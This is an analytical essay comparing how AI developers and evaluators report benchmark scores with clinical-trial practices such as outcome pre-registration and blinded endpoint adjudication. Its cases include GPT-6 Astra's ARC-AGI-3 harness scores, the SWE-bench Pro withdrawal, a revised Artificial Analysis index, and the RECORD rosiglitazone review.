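There is little evidence that outcome switching has become much rarer. *Comparison of Registered and Published Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Jones et al., 2015) reviewed 27 audits and found that a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. *Estimating the Prevalence of Discrepancies Between Study Registrations and Publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023) pooled 70 audits of 6,314 studies and put the figure between 29% and 37%. Both are well below Chan's 62%, but Chan compared articles with full protocols,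 which contain more details that an article can contradict. The two reviews also overlap, so comparing them can't show whether the rate changed.

A registry restrains authors only if someone compares it with the report, and an experiment at 13 medical journals suggests that even this may not be enough. In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials* (2022), Jones and another group of colleagues gave peer reviewers a sheet showing the primary outcome registered when enrolment began. The published primary outcome matched a clear entry registered in advance in 40 of 105 trials (38%) before reviewers received the sheet and in 27 of 68 (40%) afterwards. Neither the reviewers nor the editors had to act on the information.

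### GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize foundation runs it and scores models on how few actions they need compared with people. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, at launch, the benchmark's leaderboard allowed no custom-built harness and used the same system prompt for every model. The foundation wanted to measure the model, not the skill of the engineers around it. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

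OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 under the official rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, attributes much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, keeping the reasoning and summarizing old messages instead of dropping them (compaction). With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

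François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general-purpose settings open to every customer. He concedes that using different settings for different providers could make comparisons uneven, but accepts this if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

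GPT-6 Astra followed about five weeks later. ARC Prize tested it with its Standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, and with a new Provider Adapter harness, which retains the model's reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives all twelve results:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
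| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote discloses the two changed settings for Astra. According to the footnote, they better match real-world performance and do not specifically target the benchmark.

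TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a ratio of almost 13, because the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW had itself repeated that comparison at launch. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI's own July experiment suggests a ratio of about 2.6 when both models have the new settings, although Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, which seem to be easier. Opus 5's score also depends on its harness. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

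OpenAI chose the settings in reaction to a poor score for Sol. But it published them five weeks before Astra's launch, which is much of what a pre-registration for Astra would have required. It is not known whether OpenAI had already tried Astra on the games by then.

The July post did not say which reasoning effort would count, and the announcement reports the highest score at any effort. The choice of effort made little difference with the Provider Adapter, where all six scores are within 3.2 points of each other. The draft OpenAI sent to journalists under embargo had 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort. With the Standard harness, the choice of effort could change the score by 45 points.

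Pre-registering the harness, effort level and comparison models would have ruled out comparing 99.9% with 7.8%, but it could not have established which harness is better. In ARC Prize's view, one measures how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the other measures how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores.

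TNW reports that Emily Forlini of *Fortune* checked the rest of the announcement, much as Goldacre's team checked trials, by comparing archived copies of the page, and found five altered results. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score of a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Some changes favoured Anthropic, including two higher scores on a health benchmark.

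OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the harness and the run. This could explain even the ten-point drop. The percentages fit 36, 32 and 34 correct answers on the 41 private Tier 4 problems, so the drop would be four problems. But readers can't tell a new run from a corrected error if the page gives no reason for the change. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told *Fortune* that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should have to say what changed.

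### The timing of the SWE-bench Pro withdrawal

When OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, it called the benchmark "not perfect" and presented it as a stopgap until new evaluations were ready. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, saying that about 30% of the tasks were broken and that faulty tests can mislead decisions about safety and deployment. GPT-5.6 came out the next day, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

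Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.6*, noted that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. He suggested that this might help explain why OpenAI published its audit when it did. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), an AI-edited repost of Chinese social-media comment, says instead that OpenAI turned against the benchmark because Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, had just overtaken GPT-5.5.

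The date fits both explanations, so it isn't strong evidence for either. Developers release models so often that OpenAI could hardly have picked a week in which no competitor had recently passed it on some measure. There were also independent reasons to doubt the benchmark, which Artificial Analysis had dropped about three weeks before the audit appeared.

OpenAI's later conduct doesn't look much like outcome switching either. It published Sol's poor result a day after the audit, and The Decoder notes that it recommended no particular replacement. It could have recommended DeepSWE, a coding test released before the audit on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led by 16 points, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. The table OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra does include DeepSWE and leave out SWE-bench Pro, but it also includes tests on which Astra trailed, such as Humanity's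 Last Exam, where Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

The tasks are broken no matter who was ahead in July, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would have audited the benchmark and published its findings if its own model had been leading. OpenAI could have removed this doubt in February by announcing when it would audit SWE-bench Pro, what share of broken tasks would make it withdraw its support, and that it would publish the findings either way. It had just found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified, so a second audit was easy to foresee.

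Such an announcement would not have told readers how much of Fable 5's 15-point lead came from broken tasks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard have an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. With that second score for both models, the argument over OpenAI's motives would have mattered much less.

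### Kimi K3.1 Pro and a revised index

Artificial Analysis combines about ten tests into an Intelligence Index. In October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, entered version 4.3.2 of the index in fourth place with 55 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On 27 October, within days of the model's launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5. Kimi's score dropped to 46, and its gap to the leader grew from three points to 12. Pearl (2026) reported in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* on 29 October that Kimi had fallen to ninth place. One of the five lost places may be due to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had joined the index the day before with 59 points.

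The firm had replaced, upgraded or reweighted much of the index. It said that 60% of the new version relies on private test sets or held-out answers. That share had been 40% since early September and 20% before that. Pearl interprets the change as an attempt to curb "benchmaxxing", here meaning training a model on old test questions found online. Pearl quotes nobody who accuses the firm of targeting Kimi.

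The timing of the September revision had already raised suspicions. In the ZDNet Korea interview *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*, 장 (2026) asked co-founder George Cameron whether the revision was a response to a Korean controversy, in which Motif Technologies was eliminated from a government competition despite having the highest index score among the teams. Cameron denied any connection and said the firm applies the same standard method to every model. The revision also lifted GPT-6 Astra to second place, one day after the old version had ranked it behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

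Applying one method to all models prevents some kinds of favouritism, but the choice of tests and weights can still favour one model over another. The published scores allow a rough check for Kimi. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 at its launch, 12 points ahead of Kimi. The table shows the gap between the two models on three of the tests, multiplied by each test's weight.

| Test | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
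|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 15% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 10% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61% | 45% | 10% | 1.6 points |

These three tests of science and expert knowledge account for about 8.5 of the 12 points. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* shows that only CritPt is private, so the move to private tests can be at most part of the explanation. Terminal-Bench-Science is new enough that developers may have had little chance to train on it, but HLE-Diamond is a refined version of a test that has been public since early 2025. The pattern fits the physicist Stephen Hsu's suggestion, quoted by Pearl, that Chinese laboratories have not prioritized mathematics and science. Kimi had the highest score of all on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer terminal.

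At least one choice in version 5 depended on earlier results. The CritPt subset leaves out 30 of the 70 questions because seven frontier models had solved them in all five attempts. Rescoring the same answers this way can't change the order of those seven models, since each loses the same 30 successes, but it multiplies the gaps between their scores by 1.75. A model outside the seven may benefit, because any failures on the 30 easier questions no longer count against it.

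Artificial Analysis could have published its list of tests and their weights before Kimi's launch without revealing any private questions. Nobody could then have suspected it of choosing the tests and weights with Kimi's scores in mind. Kimi's rank would still depend on how much weight science gets, and reasonable people can disagree about whether science should make up a quarter of a general index.

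### Where the comparison with trials fails

AI benchmarks become less useful as models improve and questions leak into training data, whereas blood pressure is as good a measure of a heart drug today as it was in 2004. As early as January 2026, version 4.0 of the same index replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered with less familiar ones, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, which leaves its successors almost no room to score higher. If evaluators could never change a measure, they would soon be left with tests on which all the leading models get nearly full marks.

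The risk in changing a measure depends on whether the people choosing the new one already know how the models will do on it. Choosing a test for models that nobody has run yet is ordinary planning, just as medical researchers pick new outcomes for new trials. Artificial Analysis took a greater risk by applying new weights to models with known scores, though it could hardly have avoided this without running two separate rankings. It published Kimi's gap to the leader under both versions, so readers can see the effect of the change.

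A more basic difference is that most AI releases have no registered primary measure to switch from. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has about 40 rows, and the opening of the announcement highlights three of them, FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, on which the model scored between 98% and 100%. OpenAI had never said which results would count, so it broke no promise by choosing these. Study 329 also highlighted its best results, but it had a filed protocol, so others could later show that it had switched measures.

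An auditor of AI claims can still use a developer's previous launch table as a makeshift registry entry. The developer should explain why any test in the old table is missing from the new one. For GPT-6 Astra, this check would turn up SWE-bench Pro, though two months earlier OpenAI had at least published its reasons for dropping it.

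## What have clinical trials learned from blinded adjudication?

Even when a trial's registry entry names heart attack as the primary outcome, somebody has to decide whether a particular patient's chest pain was a heart attack. In large trials, this is often done by an endpoint adjudication committee, a group of specialists who classify each suspected outcome without knowing which treatment the patient received. Researchers have compared these rulings with the judgements of the doctors who saw the patients, and in most trials the committee made almost no difference to the result. Blinding seems to matter most when the first assessors know who is getting the new treatment and the outcome leaves room for opinion. Similar conditions often apply when people rescore an AI model.

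### From a suspected stroke to a ruling

Before the first patient joins, a charter or a section of the protocol defines each event, leaving as little as possible to personal judgment, and specifies who will rule on it. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process* (Hata, Arima and colleagues, 2013) gives the definitions for ADVANCE, a trial of blood-pressure and blood-sugar treatment in 11,140 people with diabetes. Unless an autopsy had settled the diagnosis, a heart attack required two of three signs: typical symptoms lasting at least 15 minutes, diagnostic changes on an electrocardiogram, and raised markers of heart damage in the blood.

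*Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* (Farrant, Easton and colleagues, 2019) describes the later steps for POINT, a trial of clopidogrel added to aspirin in 4,881 patients who had just had a minor stroke or a brief warning attack. When a doctor at one of the 269 sites suspected a new stroke, heart attack or major bleed, the site uploaded a checklist, a short narrative, laboratory values and redacted medical notes. Software then randomly picked two adjudicators from the right specialty, who each classified the event alone. If they disagreed, a third ruled independently. If the third agreed with neither, the committee's chair decided.

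In a typical trial, the data managers lock the database after the last ruling so that nobody can alter a classification. The statisticians link patients to their treatments only after the lock. The trial has no result until then, so the result can't influence the rulings.

Committees differ in which cases they see. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, note that there is little consensus on the best approach. In stroke trials, Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, found that some committees review only the events sites report, some also review an extra selection, and others review every patient. POINT's committee saw only reported events, so it could reject false alarms but could not find strokes that sites had missed. In ADVANCE, staff also searched the central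 records for events that sites had overlooked or mislabelled.

Even a well-designed adjudication process can have flaws. In 2011, POINT added a definition of death from vascular causes, which was part of the primary outcome, to its protocol but not to its reporting form. Analysts later had to reconstruct what the sites would have reported, and agreement with the committee on these deaths was only 58.3%. A more general weakness is that the adjudicators in both trials knew the site's diagnosis when they confirmed or refuted it, which probably makes agreement between sites and committees look better than it would if the committees had made their own diagnoses first. The Yale audit had the same problem, because its physics students read an AI's verdict before giving their own.

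### Why the result usually stays the same

The largest comparison is a 2016 Cochrane review, *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, covering 47 trials and 275,078 patients. For each trial, the reviewers calculated the odds ratio (the odds of an event with the new treatment divided by the odds without it) from the local assessments and from the committee's, then divided the first by the second. A result of 1 means both sets of assessments show the same benefit, and a result below 1 means the local assessors made the new treatment look better. The combined result was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.04.

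This happened even though the committees rejected some reported cases. In ADVANCE, local doctors reported a primary outcome in 2,443 patients. The committee confirmed 2,077 of these cases, rejected 366 and added 48. It rejected more than a quarter of the reported nonfatal strokes. Yet the estimated benefit of lowering blood pressure changed only from 8% to 9%. POINT shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

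| Comparison | Did local doctors know the treatment? | Patients with an event, local doctors | Patients with an event, committee | Risk reduction, local doctors | Risk reduction, committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVANCE, blood pressure | No | 2,443 | 2,125 | 8% | 9% |
| ADVANCE, blood sugar | Yes | 2,443 | 2,125 | 8% | 10% |
| POINT | No | 299 | 281 | 24% | 25% |

The two ADVANCE rows have the same event counts because each patient took part in both comparisons.

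When one group is compared with another, errors that are equally common in both (non-differential misclassification) largely cancel, but errors whose rate depends on the group (differential misclassification) do not. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients in each group. The table gives the number of events assessors record with and without treatment, and the relative risk, which is the first number divided by the second.

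| Assessors' errors | Drug that prevents a fifth of events | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 and 200 (0.80) | 200 and 200 (1.00) |
| They miss 10% of events in both groups | 144 and 180 (0.80) | 180 and 180 (1.00) |
| They record a false event for 5% of the healthy patients in both groups | 202 and 240 (0.84) | 240 and 240 (1.00) |
| They miss 10% of events in the treated group only | 144 and 200 (0.72) | 180 and 200 (0.90) |

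If assessors miss events at the same rate in both groups, the relative risk doesn't change, but the estimate is less precise because fewer events are counted. Equal rates of false alarms make an effective drug look slightly weaker, but they don't make a useless one look effective. Missing events only among treated patients can. In a trial of 2,000 patients, 20 such errors can make a useless drug appear to prevent a tenth of events, even though the assessors classified 99% of patients correctly.

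The rate of agreement is therefore a poor guide to whether central adjudication would change a trial's result. In a recent stroke trial described in *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale*, local and central ratings of patients' disability differed in 25.8% of cases, but none of the three drugs showed a clear effect under either set of ratings. The estimates changed a little, with the odds ratio for one drug going from 0.73, which was of borderline statistical significance, to 0.84.

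There are exceptions even for outcomes that seem clear-cut. Hata and colleagues point to PURSUIT, a trial in patients with acute coronary syndromes, where local and adjudicated diagnoses of heart attack gave importantly different estimates of the drug's effect. A new heart attack may be harder to identify in a patient who is already acutely ill with heart disease.

Committees are also expensive. Godolphin and colleagues estimate that they cost between about £2,700 and £136,000 in nine stroke trials, or roughly £2,300 for each ruling that changed an outcome. None of the stroke trials they reviewed would have reported a different result without its committee. They note that local doctors may take more care if they expect somebody to check their work, a benefit that such comparisons can't measure.

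### When the assessor knows who got the treatment

Local assessors were blinded in 35 of the 47 trials, so the combined figure of 1.00 comes mostly from trials with little bias to remove. A better way to find out what happens without blinding is to have blinded and non-blinded assessors judge the same patients separately.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials that used both blinded and non-blinded assessors, with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. The non-blinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times those of the blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). For example, if blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, non-blinded ones would typically have found about 0.51.

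The non-blinded assessors were lenient towards everyone, but more so towards patients on the new treatment. In the control groups, they recorded 18% fewer treatment failures than the blinded assessors did, and in the treated groups they recorded 35% fewer. A few such judgements could distort a trial, since reclassifying a median of 3% of the patients removed the difference between the two sets of results.

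*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) made the same comparison for outcomes rated on a scale, such as the severity of wrinkles or angina. In 16 trials, non-blinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 68%, though the confidence interval runs from 14% to 230%. A third study of the same design, cited in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, also found exaggeration for outcomes measured as the time until an event.

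The same review, however, found practically no difference (a ratio of 1.01) when it pooled four studies that compared trials with blinded assessors to different trials without them. That analysis combined objective and subjective outcomes, which would hide a bias that affects only subjective ones. But *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* looked at side effects in 858 trials and found no difference for subjective outcomes either. *The impact of blinding on trial results* concludes that a lack of blinding probably does lead assessors to overestimate benefits, and that comparisons made within trials are more reliable.

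That reading seems right, because two assessors looking at the same patient provide a much cleaner comparison than two trials that may differ in many other ways. However, most of Hróbjartsson's binary-outcome trials tested surgery or other procedures, and results varied enormously between trials. The 36% is an average for judgement calls in such trials, and there is no reason to expect the same figure elsewhere.

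Simulations suggest that a small amount of differential error can change a trial's estimated effect. In *Outcome assessment by central adjudicators in randomised stroke trials*, Godolphin, Bath and colleagues started with the committees' rulings in five real trials. They switched outcomes in the new treatment's favour, a few patients at a time, until the estimated effect differed significantly from the original one. For yes-or-no outcomes, this took between 2.1% and 6% of the patients. They also simulated errors that were equally common in both groups. In an imaginary trial of 5,000 patients with a modest treatment effect, 64.9% of the events had to be misclassified before the effect stopped being statistically significant. This figure somewhat overstates how much error a trial can tolerate, because the simulation kept the relative risk fixed. Real assessors also record events that didn't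 happen, which weakens the apparent effect, as in the table above.

Assessors who know which treatment a patient received may still measure its effect fairly. *Investigating the effect of independent, blinded digital image assessment* (Patsko, Godolphin and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of measuring ulcers in STOP GAP, a trial of two drugs for pyoderma gangrenosum, a painful ulcerating skin disease. The treating doctors, who knew which drug each patient was taking, estimated an ulcer's size from its length and width. Two administrators who didn't know traced its outline on photographs. With either method, the estimated difference in healing speed between the drugs was 0.003 square centimetres a day, which is effectively zero.

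Some of the agreement was inevitable, because the trial's main analysis used blinded measurements for 86 of the 108 patients and the doctors' own figures for the other 22. With so few patients, the trial could also have missed a moderate bias. When Patsko and colleagues multiplied the doctors' measurement errors by five in one group only, the difference rose to 0.212 but still wasn't statistically significant. STOP GAP is nevertheless a fair counterexample. A doctor's hopes have less room to affect measurements of length and width than a verdict of "improved", and both drugs were already in common use, so the doctors may not have favoured either.

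The doctors' one consistent error was to overestimate the area of the ulcers, by about five or six square centimetres on average, probably because they treated irregular shapes as ellipses. The error was similar in both groups and at both visits, so it hardly affected the comparison, even though the areas themselves were wrong.

### A committee can only judge the files it gets

The Cochrane review suggests that the effect of blinded adjudication depends on how cases reach the committee. In two trials, the committee assessed events that someone had identified independently of the non-blinded local assessors, and the ratio of odds ratios was 0.76, meaning that the local assessments favoured the new treatment more than the committee's did. In ten others, the committee judged only events that the non-blinded assessors had identified, and the ratio was 1.11. The difference between the two groups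 was statistically significant, but two trials are very few, and neither ratio is clearly different from 1 on its own. The likely explanation is that a blinded committee can't correct for a stroke that a hopeful doctor never reported. If so, close agreement between such a committee and the doctors who supply its cases is weak evidence that the doctors were unbiased.

This was the central issue in the long dispute over RECORD, a trial of GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia). In 2007 Nissen and Wolski combined data from many short trials and found signs that the drug raised the risk of heart attack. RECORD had assigned 4,447 patients to rosiglitazone or older diabetes drugs, and it found no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions. A blinded committee had ruled on the events, but the trial was open-label, so patients and their doctors knew the assigned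 treatment.

In July 2010 the FDA convened 33 advisers to consider whether rosiglitazone should stay on the market (Cohen, *Rosiglitazone*, 2010). Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, had gone through 549 case report forms from the RECORD trial. Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested* reports that he found missing events, missing information and disputed rulings, and that these problems favoured rosiglitazone by four to one. In September the FDA restricted the drug to patients who could not take alternatives. It also ordered GlaxoSmithKline to have independent scientists review RECORD, because the trial's open-label design might have biased how events were identified (I.M. Matters, *Rosiglitazone restricted to patients who can't take other drugs*, 2010).

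*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes a review by the Duke Clinical Research Institute, funded by GlaxoSmithKline. The Duke team searched for events again instead of relying on those the first committee had seen. A computer program searched the whole trial database for possible deaths, heart attacks and strokes, and staff read the forms for events the program had missed. The team removed duplicates and false leads from the resulting 2,911 suspected events and sent the remaining 2,210 to physicians, with information about the assigned drug redacted. Two physicians reviewed each event independently, and a panel of at least three settled disagreements. The physicians applied RECORD's original definitions first and then a new set that the FDA was developing.

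The results barely changed under the original definitions. The table shows hazard ratios, which compare event rates over time; a ratio below 1 favours rosiglitazone.

| Outcome | Original committee | Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular or unexplained death, heart attack or stroke | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) |
| Heart attack | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
| Stroke | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) |
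| Death from any cause | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

Although these ratios were similar, the two committees gave different causes for 52 of the 251 deaths that both had classified. Duke counted 184 deaths as cardiovascular or unexplained, while the original committee had counted 131. One reason was that the original committee tended to attribute deaths among cancer patients to cancer, while Duke's physicians called the cause unknown if the records were thin. But Duke's count was higher by 28 in the rosiglitazone group and by 25 in the other group, so the comparison between them changed little. After unblinding, members of both teams reviewed their disagreements together and changed no rulings.

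FDA reviewers presented their views on Duke's work at another advisory meeting in June 2013. According to MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*, Preston Dunnmon called the work "well conceived, well executed, and comprehensive" and saw no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated the safety outcomes. His conclusions did not cover the effect of the open-label design. Marciniak still disagreed, but NEJM's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View* (2013) reports that most of the agency's reviewers sided with Duke. In November the FDA announced it would lift the main restrictions. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, said "our level of concern is considerably reduced", according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013).

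Duke's review is good evidence that the first committee had not biased its rulings towards rosiglitazone, but weaker evidence that the files were complete. The team recovered only 328 extra person-years of follow-up, about 1% of the total, because many sites had disbanded their research groups or could no longer open their records. The physicians thought that about 35% of the events they reviewed lacked enough information for a confident decision. Neither they nor the computer program could find events that doctors had never written down. Mahaffey and colleagues acknowledge that they could not overcome other biases from the open-label design. The trial also had too few heart attacks to settle the original question, since its results are compatible with anything from a 20% lower risk to a 59% higher one.

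### How far the lesson applies to AI scores

The 47 trials in the Cochrane result came out the same on average with adjudication committees as they would have without them. By the same reasoning, a few grading errors in a benchmark should be fine for some comparisons between AI models, but this argument doesn't cover the many capability claims that are about a single model's score.

Clinical trials are designed to measure a difference between groups, so errors common to both mostly cancel out. A claim that a model "scores 84%" has no second group to cancel them. In the ADVANCE trial, local doctors judged that 21.9% of patients had a primary outcome, while the committee judged that 19.1% did. The treatment's benefit changed by one point between the two assessments, but the absolute rate, which is the figure that resembles a benchmark score, changed by almost three.

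Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 questions. A gets 840 right and B gets 800. The grader rejects 5% of the correct answers from both models and accepts no wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 84.0% | 80.0% | 4.0 points |
| Scores from the grader | 79.8% | 76.0% | 3.8 points |
| After reviewers correct only A's rejections | 84.0% | 76.0% | 8.0 points |
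| After reviewers correct both models' rejections | 84.0% | 80.0% | 4.0 points |

Without correction, the grader scores both models about four points too low, but the difference between them is nearly right, as it would be in a trial with non-differential errors. The error in A's score determines whether its developer can claim that the model exceeds 80%. When reviewers correct only A's rejections, A's score becomes exactly right, but its lead is twice the true size. The correction therefore improves a claim about A's score but distorts a claim about its lead.

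Correcting only one model's failures is like re-examining suspected strokes only among patients who took the new drug. Even if the committee never saw the drug's name, it could tell which treatment the patients received, because every file would come from the same group. Careful reviewers and redaction can't fix this, because the problem is the choice of files.

Randomisation makes the two groups of patients in a trial similar apart from the treatment, so a blinded assessor will usually make about the same mistakes in both. AI evaluators can't assume this, because two models can answer the same questions in very different styles. A grader can favour one style without knowing either model's name, as the scorer that favoured terse answers did. Evaluators therefore have to estimate a blinded grader's error rates separately for each model to find out whether they are similar.

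AI evaluators have a much easier job in another respect. Duke's physicians were working years later from incomplete notes about patients who had died or moved away. An evaluator who has saved every output can recheck any of them, including those nobody questioned at the time, and may find events that went unreported. A trial committee might have to request records from hundreds of hospitals to do the same.

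The medical evidence also suggests prioritizing blinded adjudication for the most subjective outcomes. A patient's death is a clear outcome, and an exact match with a number that a model could hardly have guessed is nearly as clear, provided the reference answer is right. Deciding whether a proof is complete, or whether a report covers what the user asked for, takes more judgment, as does deciding whether a wound has healed. In Hróbjartsson's trials with binary outcomes, the ratio was 0.55 for the most subjective outcomes and 0.93 for the moderately subjective ones. The trend was not statistically significant, but it is in the expected direction, since a reviewer who hopes a particular model will do well has more room to favor it when marking an essay than when checking a sum.

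## What can graders of AI output be blinded to?

The model's name, the first grader's verdict, the official answer and the leaderboard can each sway a reviewer of AI output, whereas adjudicators in a clinical trial mainly need to be blinded to which treatment the patient received. Evaluators can hide most of this information from reviewers, but not all of it at once, and not from everyone.

### Six things to hide

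| What to hide | What reviewers might do if they knew it | How to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its developer | Give a favoured model the benefit of the doubt | Use random codes and delete product names |
| The original verdict | Defer to the grader, or look for reasons to overrule it | Mix accepted and rejected outputs |
| The reference answer | Accept a wrong answer because it looks official | Withhold it until they have ruled once |
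| Other reviewers' opinions | Follow the first or most senior person to speak | Collect separate written rulings |
| The current total score | Stop checking once the score looks right | Leave totals with someone who doesn't review |
| The effect of a ruling on the ranking | Settle close cases so that a particular model leads | Withhold rankings and mix outputs from several models |

Hiding one item often depends on hiding another. A reviewer who doesn't know the model's name but knows that the grader rejected every output in a batch can still tell that rulings can only raise a score. The team has to mix in outputs that the grader accepted to hide the direction of the score change, and also outputs from rival models to hide the effect on the ranking.

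Some jobs can't be done fully blind. A reviewer has to read a reference answer to decide whether it is wrong, and a programmer repairing a grader has to know which outputs it rejected. But the reviewer doesn't need the verdicts and the programmer doesn't need the model names, so it helps to give the two jobs to different people. Once a developer has announced that its model scores 84%, the team can't hide that total, but it can still hide which outputs contributed to it.

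### The order of release

Reviewers can eventually see most of this information, as long as they commit to a ruling before each new piece arrives. A sensible order is:

1. The question alone, so that reviewers can work out an answer or note what a good one needs.
2. The output, under a code. Reviewers rule on it and record how sure they are.
3. The reference answer. Reviewers may change their ruling, but the first one stays on file.
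4. The original grader's verdict and its reasons.
5. The other reviewers' rulings, if they disagree.
6. The model names, scores and rankings, once every ruling is final.

In the question about seven pens, a reviewer who does the sum first will get £6 and question the answer key's incorrect £7.20. A reviewer who sees £7.20 first may justify it by assuming that the shop allows only one free pen per customer.

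Many graders see the official solution from the start. INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool*, a guide for people who mark mathematical solutions, describes a screen with the problem at the top, the model's attempt on the left and the official solution on the right. Seeing the official solution saves time on a long proof, but it also makes it easier to miss an error in that solution or to mistrust an attempt that takes a different route.

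The fifth step matters because discussion can resolve a misunderstanding but can also produce agreement that isn't worth much. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes training a model for olympiad mathematics, uses a jury procedure that separates the two stages. The judges first mark each proof separately, and if their marks are within two points of each other, the lowest one counts. Otherwise they all mark the proof again after seeing the first-round assessments, and the lowest new mark counts. The first round shows how far the judges agreed independently. Taking the lowest mark protects against a lenient judge, but it also lets one mistaken judge fail a correct proof.

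### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists often hide a result from the people calculating it. Anyone measuring a constant of nature has to look for faults in the apparatus and the software. If they stop looking when the result matches the accepted value, the remaining faults will tend to be those that keep it at that value. In a blind analysis, researchers make their corrections and estimate their uncertainty before they see the result.

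Joshua Klein and Aaron Roodman's 2005 review, *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, traces the idea to the 1930s, when Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His result depended on an angle in the apparatus. He asked his machinist to choose an angle of roughly 340 degrees and didn't measure it exactly until he had finished the rest of the analysis, so during that analysis he couldn't steer the answer towards anyone's earlier value.

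Software can do the same job with a hidden offset. KTeV, an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago, measured a tiny asymmetry between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons. While the team worked on the analysis, its program displayed

shown value = s × true value + C

where C was a secret random constant and s was secretly either +1 or −1. The constant hid the result. The random sign was needed because, with the constant alone, the physicists could still have seen whether each correction pushed the result up or down.

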